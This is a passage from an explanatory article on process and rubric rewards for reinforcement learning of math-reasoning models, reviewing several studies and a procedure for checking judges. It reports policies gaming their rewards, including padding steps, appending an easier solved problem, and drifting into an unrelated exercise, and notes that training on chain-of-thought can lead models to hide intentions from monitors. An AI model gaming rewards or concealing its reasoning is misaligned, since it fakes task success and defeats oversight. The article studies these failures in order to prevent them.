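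This explanation rests on the order of events in one run, so something else could have caused both the repetition and the collapse. It's also unclear how much the doubled process rewards contributed. Still, the run shows that mixing in correct answers doesn't always keep training stable. It also shows how little time a team may have to step in, since PURE saved a copy of the policy only every 50 steps.

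### Rewards that depend on the number of steps

Averaging the step scores, unlike taking their minimum, still allows padding to raise a solution's score. The average doesn't grow merely because a solution has more steps, but it rises when an added step scores above it. In the four-step example, adding a harmless step with a score of 0.8 raises the average from 0.35 to 0.44.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in training. Its PRM is a language model that marks each step as correct or incorrect, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the solution. In the best version, it also explains its reasoning before marking each step. This makes it more like a rubric judge than PURE's PRM is. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tried several ways of turning the marks into a reward.

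One design combined the verdict with the share of steps marked correct:

*reward = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps)*

A failed solution with two wrong steps out of ten receives a reward of 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. If the policy splits the eight correct steps into 38 tiny ones, the two errors are now among 40 steps, and the reward rises to 0.38. In a group where every solution fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn this small difference into a large advantage. The policy learned to write more steps. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, with separate steps for remarks such as "97 is another number in base b". This design had the lowest accuracy of the four the team compared.

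Selective advantage, another design, also suffered from step inflation, even though it didn't reward the share of correct steps. It takes the advantage that the verdict gives to the whole solution and sets it to zero for wrong steps in successful solutions and correct steps in failed ones, which should improve credit assignment. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM checked long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as wrong, so nearly every step kept its positive advantage in solutions that the PRM accepted. Selective advantage still had the highest accuracy of the four designs, averaging 44.0 per cent over three benchmarks, against 41.1 for the verdict alone.

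A third design, which Rahman and colleagues took from an earlier method called RL Tango, produced the opposite behaviour. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. In this design, each step earns +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in its solution. Training then subtracts the average over all steps of all solutions in the group and divides by the standard deviation. For each step, it adds up the results from that step to the end of the solution.

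For example, suppose a group contains two flawless solutions, one with a single step and one with ten. The single step earns 1, and each of the ten earns 0.1. The average over all eleven steps is about 0.18, so the single step is above average and the other ten are below. After scaling and adding up, the single step gets +3.16, and the first step of the longer solution gets −3.16. These numbers count for only a fifth of the final advantage, but they favor the shorter solution in every such group. The mistake resembles the one behind PURE's giant steps, since both calculations subtract an average once per step and so penalize solutions for having more steps.

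The most destructive exploit arose when the reward was the PRM's verdict alone, without step scores. Policies learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an easier one that they could solve. In one case, a policy asked how many minutes a walk takes answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ more than once. The PRM graded the matrix problem and gave full marks. With both versions of the PRM that check individual steps, average reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while benchmark accuracy fell to almost zero. A version that gave only a verdict resisted the exploit until about training step 400, then failed suddenly.

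The remedy was a format rule that takes a few lines of code to enforce. A response earns a reward only if it has exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. Without this rule, training on the verdicts of the PRM that writes explanations had failed almost completely. With it, the same training averaged 47.4 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 for ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers. The rule blocks only this exploit, which the team found by reading the policy's outputs.

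### Earlier attempts to limit step rewards

Half a year before PURE, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that summing PRM scores encourages padding. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on outcome rewards plus scores from a PRM whose training steps were labeled automatically, as in *Math-Shepherd*. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Solve", followed by single words and an emoji, and received a total return of 146. Some of these steps scored as low as 0.12, but even steps rated as probably wrong added to the total, because the PRM's scores were probabilities, which are never negative.

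After one pass through the training data, the policy's accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9 to 11.2 per cent. Training with outcome rewards alone raised it to 30.6 per cent. Normalizing the PRM's scores only delayed the drop. Accuracy was 29.7 per cent after the second pass and 12.4 per cent after the fifth.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. One, *clipping*, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so a good step gets no reward and a bad one gets a penalty. With a threshold of 0.5, the four steps of the earlier example get returns of −1.1, −1.1, −1.1 and 0, the same pattern as under PURE's minimum rule. Unlike that rule, clipping adds up penalties, so a solution with several bad steps is penalized more than a solution with one.

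The other fix, called *Delta*, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score and leaves the last step to the outcome reward. When training adds up these differences, the later scores cancel, so each step's return is its own score. In the example, the returns are 0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and 0. Padding can't build up a large total, and the two sound steps keep the positive credit they lose under the minimum rule.

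Both fixes prevented the collapse. Together they brought accuracy to 31.4 per cent, less than a percentage point higher than with outcome rewards alone. The experiment is good evidence that the fixes make PRM scores safe to add in this setting, but weaker evidence that adding them is worth the effort.

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (October 2024) proposed rewarding each step for its *progress*. They use a second policy, the prover, that tries to finish the solution from any given point. A step's progress is the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. Restating the question leaves that chance unchanged and earns nothing. When they instead rewarded steps with a strong prover's chance of success itself, the resulting policies only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a useless step, so the step gets a high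 score.

Using the policy itself as the prover adds nothing in theory, because ordinary training on outcomes already gives the same update. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one rarely succeeds at all, so the success rates of either barely differ between good and bad steps. Suppose the policy has a 10 per cent chance of success after one step and a 30 per cent chance after another. A prover that runs the policy four times, and succeeds if any attempt is right, has chances of 34 and 76 per cent, which widens the gap from 20 points to 42. With 32 attempts, the chances are 97 and almost 100 per cent, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points.

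In reinforcement learning with two of Google's Gemma models, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 per cent over outcome rewards alone and made training about six times as sample-efficient. The smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, was the best prover for both policies, even though both soon became stronger than it. Gao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, but the two studies used different models, training methods and rewards.

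PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), which Cui and colleagues published in February 2025, avoids step labels altogether. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model can learn to score steps from nothing but right and wrong final answers. The method uses two copies of a language model. One stays fixed, and the other learns to make responses with right answers more probable, relative to the fixed copy, and responses with wrong answers less so. The reward for a token is then

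*β × log(probability under the trained copy ÷ probability under the fixed copy)*

where β is a scaling constant. If the trained copy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the fixed copy gives it 0.2, the reward is about +0.41β. If the trained copy gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.69β. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole response, and that total is what the model trains to match to the outcome.

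PRIME keeps updating its PRM during training and combines the process rewards with outcome rewards, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include later methods. New rollouts provide new outcome labels for these updates, so the PRM can adapt as the policy changes. This addresses the problem in *Math-Shepherd*, where a fixed reward model became less useful as the policy improved.

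It is less clear that these token rewards contain much information about the reasoning. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a mismatch, which is that the model trains on complete responses but then has to score partial ones. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, argue that when the label is only right or wrong, PRIME just distributes the outcome reward over the steps. They compared it with training on outcome rewards alone, and the results were mixed:

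| Policy | Task | PRIME (%) | Outcome rewards only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | mathematics | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | coding | 25.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | coding | 31.1 | 35.5 |

Wu and colleagues were testing a competing method and used PRIME's default settings where they could, so PRIME might do better with careful tuning. It also applies to fewer tasks than a written rubric. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME works only when the outcome is either right or wrong, which excludes tasks whose results deserve partial credit.

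## Writing the rubric and checking the judge

A team that uses a prompted judge instead of a trained PRM still has to write down what good reasoning looks like. It can use one scale for every problem, which takes minutes to write, or a separate list of criteria for each problem. A separate list gives the judge more to check against, but may lead it to mark down a valid solution that the list's writer didn't anticipate.

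### One scale for every problem

Tan and colleagues use one general rubric for all problems. They adapted its three levels (1, 0.5 and 0) from the grading standard of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that verifies its own mathematics. The same prompt works for algebra, geometry and number theory, and the judge needs only a reference solution for each problem.

A scale this general penalizes short valid solutions the most. A solution that skips some routine algebra can get 0.5 for omitting details, the same score as a solution with a small error. The prompt also requires a solution to prove any known result it cites before it can earn a 1. This rule makes more sense for proofs than for problems with a numerical answer, and a judge that applied it strictly would mark down a student for using a standard theorem without proving it.

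Tan and colleagues also wrote a version with five levels:

| Score | Five-level rubric |
|---|---|
| 1 | every step correct and justified, edge cases handled |
| 0.75 | sound reasoning, only cosmetic gaps such as skipped routine algebra |
| 0.5 | right approach and conclusion, but one important step lacks a justification or has a recoverable error |
| 0.25 | right answer, but a flaw means that it doesn't follow |
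| 0 | wrong conclusion, or no attempt at the question |

This separates the short solution from the faulty one. It also settles the score for the rollout that correctly reached 3x = 15 and then answered x = 4, which could get 0 or 0.5 with three levels and now gets 0. The policy in this experiment did better than the one trained with three levels, but Tan and colleagues also switched to a judge six times as large, so the improvement may not be due to the finer scale.

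### Criteria distilled from right and wrong solutions

The judge needs a list of criteria for each problem, because a general scale can't specify which steps matter in a particular one. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions three existing ways to get such lists for other tasks: people write them by hand, a stronger model derives them from its own answer, or a model contrasts good responses with bad ones. Writing them by hand is infeasible for most teams, since a training set of 16,000 problems with seven or eight criteria each needs more than 120,000 criteria. Deriving them from a single answer makes that answer's approach look like the only one.

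Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, use the contrast between good and bad solutions. They call their training method SRaR, and they made its rubrics in three stages:

1. GPT-5, a much stronger model than the policy, solves each problem several times.
2. A check against the known answer sorts these solutions into correct and flawed ones.
3. GPT-5 reads both groups, with their labels and the right answer, and writes a rubric of at most eight lines.

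Each rubric line has one of four types. A SUGGEST item is a step that a standard solution should contain, a PITFALL is a mistake to avoid, a BONUS is an especially clever or efficient idea, and an ANSWER line gives the expected result. The prompt requires SUGGEST and ANSWER lines, allows the other two types only if GPT-5 is confident about them, and forbids any check on formatting. The 16,560 rubrics average 4.6 SUGGEST items, 1.3 PITFALLs and 0.7 BONUS items, plus the ANSWER line.

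The pipeline draws on failures observed in GPT-5. According to Xie and colleagues, this means it targets errors that a policy is likely to make, but a policy with 8 billion parameters probably makes different and simpler mistakes. About 97 per cent of the rubrics contain a PITFALL. For any problem that GPT-5 solved every time, there was no failure to draw on, so any PITFALL must be GPT-5's guess at what could go wrong.

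The team had another model, Gemini-3-Flash, check 51,583 rubric items from about 8,000 problems. It accepted 98 per cent of them, and two of the paper's authors agreed with it on 92 of 100 items. If each of the 1,027 rejected items belonged to a different problem, about one rubric in eight would contain a bad item. The check covered only whether an item was mathematically correct, relevant and of the right type, so a SUGGEST item could pass and still describe a step that a good solution doesn't need.

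### Grading three solutions

One problem from the training set shows how this happens. Nonzero real numbers x and y satisfy x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). The answer is 10, and GPT-5's rubric, slightly shortened, is:

- SUGGEST: multiplies the two equations to get (x + 1/y)(y + 1/x) = 12
- SUGGEST: expands the product correctly to xy + 2 + 1/(xy)
- SUGGEST: concludes from this that xy + 1/(xy) = 10
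- PITFALL: expands the product wrongly, especially by leaving out the 2
- BONUS: finds the value directly from the expansion, without solving for x or y
- ANSWER: the final value is 10

Here are three solutions to grade.

*Solution A* multiplies the equations to get 12. It expands the left side to xy + 1 + 1 + 1/(xy), subtracts 2 and answers 10.

*Solution B* also gets 12, but expands the left side to xy + 1/(xy) and answers 12.

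*Solution C* substitutes x = 3 − 1/y into the second equation instead of multiplying the two equations. This gives 3y² − 12y + 4 = 0, so y = (6 ± 2√6)/3 and x = (3 ± √6)/2. Multiplying the matching pairs gives xy = 5 ± 2√6. The reciprocal of 5 + 2√6 is 5 − 2√6, so xy + 1/(xy) is 10 in both cases.

Xie and colleagues divide 0.8 points among a problem's SUGGEST items, −1 among its PITFALL items and 1 among its BONUS items. The ANSWER line gets none of these points because a separate reward covers the final answer.

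| Item | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUGGEST: multiply | +0.27 | yes | yes | no |
| SUGGEST: expand | +0.27 | yes | no | no |
| SUGGEST: conclude | +0.27 | yes | no | no |
| PITFALL: wrong expansion | −1.00 | no | yes | no |
| BONUS: direct route | +1.00 | yes | unclear | no |
| **Rubric total** | | **1.80** | **−0.73 or 0.27** | **0** |
| Final answer | | right | wrong | right |

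Solution C is valid but earns nothing, and Solution B may even outscore it. The judge is told to grant a BONUS if the student "used that approach", and B did use the direct route, despite making a mistake. A judge applying the instruction literally would give B the point, cancelling the penalty for the mistake. Xie and colleagues want BONUS items to reward a good idea even if the solution later goes wrong, but here the good idea and the error are in the same step.

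SRaR attaches each item to a step rather than training on these totals. It compares the scores with those of other rollouts and adds the result to an advantage based on the answer, so C still gets credit for being right. But C is reinforced less than A, and if this happens often enough, the policy will tend to drop the longer route. That might be good here, since A's method is neater, but on another problem the rubric might steer the policy away from a method that generalizes better.

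In a sample of 100 rollouts from the team's own training runs, solutions with right answers satisfied only 74 per cent of their SUGGEST items. Some of the unmet items must reflect alternative routes, but skipped steps and judging errors would produce the same figures. No solution with a wrong answer earned a BONUS in this sample, which suggests either that the judge didn't apply the items too literally or that few failed attempts contained anything clever.

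Xie and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics from a single strong model may favour the kind of reasoning that model tends to use. They suggest having several models write the rubrics and people check them. Wording the items by result instead of method, or letting the judge accept a valid substitute for a SUGGEST item, would be easier but only a partial remedy. Either change would make judging harder, because the judge would have to assess on its own whether unfamiliar mathematics is sound.

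### Criteria that recur in successful attempts

Jia and colleagues take the criteria from the policy's own correct solutions instead of using a stronger solver. Their policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads images as well as text, and many of its problems include diagrams. They first trained it on answers alone for one pass over about 39,000 problems. Then it attempted each problem eight times. If more than three attempts got the right answer, a 120-billion-parameter language model compared the correct ones and listed the steps they shared.

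The rationale is that a step found in most successful attempts is probably necessary, while a step found in only one or two is probably a detour or a mistake that didn't matter. Because mistakes can also recur, the prompt requires the comparing model to verify every calculation and leave out wrong ones, even if several attempts contain them. If the attempts are too contradictory, the model must return an empty rubric.

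The model that writes the rubrics is about seventeen times as large as the policy, so the paper's claim to work without stronger teacher models holds only for solving the problems. The rubrics are short, with 3.5 criteria on average, and two graduate students gave 100 of them a mean rating of 4.18 out of 5. Jia and colleagues call the students' agreement strong, but the two students' ratings differed by 0.82 points on average, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

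Requiring four correct attempts leaves a third of the problems, mostly hard ones, without a rubric. If the policy solves a problem half the time, it has a 64 per cent chance of at least four successes in eight attempts. If it solves the problem a quarter of the time, the chance is only 11 per cent. Hard problems are also where whole groups of rollouts fail, so the rubric is usually missing where partial credit would be most useful.

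The rubric can penalise valid solutions that the policy rarely finds. If a method appears in only one of eight attempts, its steps are left out of the rubric because they don't recur, and later rollouts that use it score lower. These rubrics therefore favour the policy's own habits, as SRaR's favour GPT-5's. The judge's prompt includes an instruction to accept equivalent formulas and different notation, which prevents only the most superficial form of this problem.

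During training, a smaller judge reads the rollout and the rubric but not the image. The rubric reward is the share of criteria that the rollout satisfies, and training uses a weighted sum of this reward and the answer reward. Jia and colleagues noticed that models often reached one answer in their reasoning and then wrote down another, so they report both ordinary accuracy and a stricter figure that counts a right answer only if it matches the conclusion of the reasoning. The table shows averages over five benchmarks.

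| Training | Right answer (%) | Right answer that matches the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| Answers only | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| Answers and a judge without problem rubrics | 53.1 | 49.4 |
| Answers and a judge with problem rubrics | 55.3 | 53.2 |

The difference between the last two rows is the best direct evidence in these studies that problem-specific criteria are worth writing. A judge without them didn't improve ordinary accuracy, but it did reduce the number of right answers that contradict the reasoning, and the rubrics reduced it further. Answer-only training made such contradictions more common, widening the gap between the columns from 3.8 points before training to 6.7.

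The strict figure measures only whether the reasoning and the answer agree, so a model that makes an error and follows it consistently to an answer that happens to be correct still passes. Another language model checks for this agreement. On 100 cases that the team verified by hand, it found over 85 per cent of the contradictions, with precision above 90 per cent.

Results improved steadily as more of the training problems were given rubrics, with a clear gain at just 20 per cent. Jia and colleagues also say that the rubrics stabilized training. In their plots, the answer reward swings late in the answer-only run but rises smoothly in the run with rubrics. Between steps 160 and 280, the run without rubrics has a growing share of responses whose reasoning contradicts the answer, always above 20 per cent, while the share stays around 10 per cent with rubrics. This is encouraging, but swings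 in the training reward aren't a collapse, and the answer-only policy still ended well above its starting accuracy.

### Does the judge grade as people do?

A good rubric helps little if the judge misapplies it. Tan and colleagues tested their judge, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, on 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, one for each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. Three annotators graded the same solutions with the same rubric and reference solutions, without knowing the judge's scores or which model had written the solutions. The human score was their majority vote.

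The judge gave exactly the same score as the majority on 91.2 per cent of the 500 solutions, and on 94.6 per cent of the 332 with a right answer. Converting the published percentages for those 332 into counts gives this table:

| Judge's score | Humans gave 0 | Humans gave 0.5 | Humans gave 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 70 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 234 |

Most solutions with a right answer deserve full marks, so high agreement is partly a matter of course. The annotators gave a 1 to 238 of the 332, which means that a judge that always answered 1 would match them 72 per cent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

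*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the counts in the table, chance agreement is about 59 per cent and kappa is about 0.87, so the judge is doing much more than guessing the most common grade.

The judge is less reliable on solutions with wrong answers. It agreed with the humans on 456 of all 500 solutions and on 314 of the 332 with right answers, which leaves agreement on 142 of the 168 with wrong answers, or 85 per cent. The lower agreement does little harm in the method of Tan and colleagues, which grades the reasoning only when the answer is right, but it matters a lot if a team uses the rubric score as the whole reward.

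Xie and colleagues used the same judge model for a different task, deciding whether each rubric item applies and which step it belongs to. Two of them labelled 664 items from 100 rollouts and agreed with the judge on 89.3 per cent of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. Where both they and the judge named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7 per cent of the time. So even when the judge correctly identifies a mistake, it may well penalise the wrong step.

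The two checks have opposite strengths. Tan and colleagues used three blinded annotators, but their 500 solutions came from the base model before any training. Xie and colleagues sampled rollouts from checkpoints between training steps 20 and 200, so the rollouts include habits the policy had picked up from the reward. But their annotators were co-authors, and they sampled only ten rollouts per checkpoint.

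Checking a judge on an untrained policy can make it look safer than it is. In Tan and colleagues' sample of 500 solutions, the judge was almost as accurate on the longest quarter, which averaged about 1,500 tokens, as on the shortest (94.0 per cent against 95.2). When they trained a policy on the judge's scores alone, the policy's responses grew to about 6,500 tokens, and on hard problems it drifted into a neat solution of an unrelated exercise about vectors. The sample does not show how the judge handles text like that.

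A sample with one solution per problem also can't show whether the judge correctly ranks several rollouts for the same problem. Ranking errors can do some damage even if the judge is right about 98 per cent of the solutions that deserve a 1. In the table, it gave a 0.5 to 4 of the 238 solutions that humans rated 1. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and deserve a 1. If the judge makes this mistake independently at the same rate, about 13 per cent of such groups will contain at least one 0.5. When exactly one rollout gets a 0.5, normalization gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as the only wrong answer in a group would get.

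### A procedure for checking a judge

These studies suggest a test that one or two people can run in a few days.

1. **Sample from the policy in training.** Start with the base model, then add rollouts from every twentieth step or so. Take several rollouts for each problem, and check whether the judge puts them in the same order as people do.
2. **Include enough bad solutions.** Only 11 of the 332 solutions above received a 0 from the judge. One more disagreement among them would change the agreement rate for that score by nine points. A random sample usually has too few of the grades that matter most.
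3. **Have people grade blind.** Give two or three of them exactly what the judge sees, and measure how often they agree with each other. If they disagree as often as the raters of Uesato and colleagues did, the rubric needs rewriting before anyone blames the judge.
4. **Separate the results.** Report agreement for right and wrong answers separately, along with kappa. Count undeserved high scores separately from undeserved low ones, since a policy can exploit the first kind. With about 330 solutions and 95 per cent agreement, the margin of error is around 2.4 points either way. With 100 solutions and 90 per cent agreement, it is about 6.
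5. **Try to fool the judge.** Grade an empty reply, a solution with padding, one with an easier problem solved at the end, and one with a plausible error in the middle. None of these changes should raise the score. Irrelevant changes to the prompt shouldn't affect it either. When Tan and colleagues swapped the order of the reference solution and the rollout, the score stayed the same in 326 of 332 cases.
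6. **Keep checking during training.** Read the rollouts that get top marks from the judge and fail the answer check. A program can pick these out for free, and each one is a mistake by the judge, an overgenerous rubric or a mistake by the answer checker.

The last step is the most important because the first five show only how the judge behaves on existing text, and further training will produce new kinds of text.

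### Repeatability, size and cost

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same rollout. Xie and colleagues graded ten rollouts ten times each, and the verdicts agreed 98.3 per cent of the time. The choice of step agreed 99.7 per cent of the time.

If the judge nearly always repeats its verdict but agrees with people 89 per cent of the time, then most of its disagreements with people are mistakes it makes every time. A policy can learn to exploit these consistent errors, whereas random ones tend to average out over many rollouts. Setting the judge to always pick its most probable words, as Tan and colleagues do, makes the scores more repeatable but no more accurate.

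The size of the judge seems to matter less than one might expect. Xie and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with three judges:

| Judge | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70.9 |

An older method that merges the rubric into one score per response reached 69.0 with the default judge. Xie and colleagues conclude that SRaR doesn't need a strong judge, but that the judge's ability limits the gain. That limit is hard to see in the table, where the 4-billion-parameter judge did as well as the 30-billion one. A small judge may be enough because the rubric contains the key steps and even the right intermediate results, so the judge mostly has to compare the rollout with the list. It would probably do worse with a general scale, because it would have to work out whether each step is valid.

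Grading noticeably increases the compute needed for training. Jia and colleagues report that each step took about 40 per cent longer with the judge, even though it checked all the criteria for a rollout in one call. Tan and colleagues ran their 20-billion-parameter judge on two GPUs and the 120-billion-parameter one on eight high-end GPUs, where it graded about 9.4 solutions per second. At that speed, grading all 1,024 rollouts of a training step would take 109 seconds, or 33 hours over 1,090 steps. The actual time is lower because their method skips rollouts with wrong answers.

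The longest responses may not fit in the judge's context. In Tan and colleagues' setup, the judge can handle 8,192 tokens in total, including the problem, the rubric and a reference solution, but the policy's response alone can be that long. A team should decide in advance how to score responses that don't fit, because a judge given only the beginning of a long solution may miss an error at the end.

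### Should the judge read private reasoning?

In the setups described so far, the judge reads a written solution. Xie and colleagues, for example, train versions of Qwen3 with the separate thinking mode switched off, so the steps the model writes are its whole response. Many current models first reason at length in a private *chain of thought* and then write an answer for the user. OpenAI describes its o-series models as trained by reinforcement learning to "think before they answer". A team training such a model has to decide whether the judge sees the chain of thought.

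The case for showing the private reasoning to the judge is that the model does most of its problem-solving there. A model can guess an answer and then write a tidy derivation for it, and a judge that reads only the derivation will reward it. The private reasoning also makes up most of the tokens, so without it the judge can't assign credit precisely for most of what the policy writes. Someone who wants to stop a model from going in circles, or from checking the same line thirty times, also has reason to grade the text where this happens.

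One objection is that ordinary rubrics suit finished solutions, while good private reasoning contains false starts, rough estimates and errors that the model later catches. A judge using the three-level scale could lower the score for those errors, and a PITFALL item could penalize a mistake the model corrected two lines later. The policy might then learn to avoid exploring or to stop flagging its own mistakes.

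The more serious objection concerns safety. People and automated monitors can read a model's private reasoning for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't, such as cheating on a test. This works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is going to do. Researchers have found that training against what a model writes in its reasoning can lead it to conceal its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. A grader can create this pressure even if it doesn't look for bad intentions, because rewarding reasoning that looks careful and orderly encourages the policy to make its reasoning look that way.

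OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show the private chain of thought to automated graders. It also publishes tests of how much a monitor can learn from its models' reasoning, and has added results to the system cards of several older models. OpenAI still considers it an open question whether such monitoring can remain a reliable safety layer.

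One compromise is to let the model reason privately, have it write out a full solution, and grade only the solution. This gives up some credit assignment, and the solution may leave out how the model found the answer. That seems acceptable for mathematics, because a complete and valid derivation is worth rewarding however the model found it. It is less acceptable for tasks in which the judge can't tell from the written result whether the model took a forbidden shortcut.

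The judge's scores can still affect the private reasoning even when the judge doesn't see it. Since GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a high score for the solution also makes the private reasoning before it more likely. If a way of thinking tends to produce solutions that the judge overrates, training will reinforce it. A team could apply the rubric's part of the advantage only to the tokens of the written solution, and the answer reward's part to all tokens. That would weaken the judge's influence on the reasoning but not remove it, since the same network writes both parts.

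## Using the rubric score as the whole reward

The simplest way to train on a judge's scores is to drop the answer check and use the rubric score as the only reward. Two teams tried this on mathematics problems. One team's policy solved far more hard problems with sound reasoning than a policy trained on answers, while the other's ended up with a perfect reward but only 2.4 per cent accuracy.

### A grader built to catch miracle steps

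Yuan, Mang and colleagues report the successful run in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025). A *miracle step* is a jump to a correct result that nothing earlier in the solution justifies. In one example, a model writes a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and gives the correct value, x = 73, in the next line.

Yuan and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling answers from its training data. To test this, they had an answer-trained policy reply without any reasoning and checked whether the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers. It was in 83 per cent of cases with miracle steps and 63 per cent of cases with other flawed reasoning. This fits the memory explanation, but they acknowledge that easily guessed answers could produce the same pattern.

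They then built a grader, the Rubric Reward Model, in three stages:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much stronger model than the policy, writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. The prompt forbids criteria tied to one method and asks for observable actions, such as correctly writing the distance formula. The team discards problems that Gemini itself gets wrong.
2. Gemini grades solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. Some of the solutions are its own and others come from the weaker baseline model. In a manual check of 1,320 grades, the team found 12 too high and 7 too low.
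3. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, learns to reproduce the grades, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 minus a tenth of the distance from Gemini's grade, so giving a 6 where Gemini gave an 8 earns 0.8.

The finished grader reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, without a separate reference solution, then writes an analysis and gives a score. Even among solutions it gave the top score of 10, 17.6 per cent had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, compared with 98.2 per cent of those it rated 0.

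The policy also started from Qwen3-4B-Base and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. Its reward was the grader's score divided by ten, with no bonus for a right answer. A wrong solution could therefore receive partial credit. The team trained a second policy the same way but rewarded it only for right answers.

They compared the two policies by *Pass@N*, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled solutions has the right answer. *Verified Pass@N* counts a problem only if at least one solution has the right answer and also passes Gemini's check of its reasoning steps. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7 per cent with answer-only training and 62.6 per cent with rubric training. Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher with rubric training, at 83.9 per cent compared with 57.9, so the rubric did more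 than improve the reasoning on problems the policy could already answer.

These figures measure what a policy can do in 1,024 attempts, not how often a single attempt succeeds. Gemini's mistakes can also inflate them, because a problem counts as solved if Gemini accepts just one flawed solution. If Gemini independently accepts 3 per cent of flawed solutions, a problem with 100 flawed solutions that reach the right answer has a 95 per cent chance of being counted as solved. But such mistakes probably don't explain the gain. In a sample that people also labelled, Gemini wrongly accepted 8 of the answer-trained policy's 152 flawed solutions and only 1 of the rubric-trained policy's 153.

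Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, from 175 to 50. Cases where the policy ignored a necessary condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to more detailed solutions with more places to make a mistake. These counts all exclude flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so the total number of miracle steps may have fallen by less than 71 per cent.

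Rubric training also made responses longer. Yuan and colleagues argue that this wasn't reward hacking, because longer responses were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24). I don't think the correlation rules out reward hacking, since hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more errors, which would make it negative even if the grader favoured length. A better test would compare length with the grader's score among solutions to the same problem.

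### The run that collapsed

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using scores from a prompted judge, GPT-OSS-20B, as the reward. The judge used their general three-level scale. Training seemed to go well for the first 300 steps, as accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, rose from 32.8 to 44.0 per cent.

Then the responses began to lengthen rapidly. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as stagnating between steps 300 and 600, but when the final crash began it was 29.6 per cent, lower than the untrained model's. Within another 100 steps it fell to 2.4 per cent. The average training reward kept rising and reached the maximum of 1.0 by step 1,000.

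Tan and colleagues think a feedback loop caused this. Suppose all eight rollouts for a hard problem are wrong. An answer checker gives each of them 0, so the group has no effect on the policy. But if the judge mistakenly gives 0.5 to one long, confident solution and 0 to the rest, GRPO gives that solution an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The next batch contains more solutions like it, and the judge makes the same mistake more often. Once six of the eight solutions in a group get 0.5 this way, the two that still get 0 have an advantage of −1.73, even if they are real attempts to solve the problem.

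The loop also explains why the policy didn't recover. Once every rollout gets a 1, the reward no longer pushes the policy in any direction. This run had no penalty for drifting from an older copy of the model, so nothing else pulled it back. The evidence for the loop is indirect, though, and rests mainly on length rising before accuracy crashed.

A small case study shows what the policy had learned. One problem is to find all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1, and the answer is n = 1. The team sampled three solutions from the collapsed policy at step 1,000. Each began by setting up the condition and checking small cases. After 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, each switched to the same unrelated exercise, finding the t that makes the vectors (t, 1) and (1, −2) perpendicular. All three solved t − 2 = 0 and put 2 in the answer box. The untrained model solved the original problem in all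 three attempts, using 866 tokens on average.

The judge had a reference solution, and its rubric gives 0 to an off-topic solution, so it should have given the vector exercise a 0. Tan and colleagues suggest that the judge responded to the exercise's neat, complete look, but they don't report the scores it gave these three solutions.

Another, more mundane cause may be the judge's limit of 8,192 tokens. Late in the run, responses averaged about 6,500 tokens, which left roughly 1,700 for everything else, including the judge's own analysis. If the software cut anything short, some scores may have meant very little. Tan and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

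### What could explain the difference

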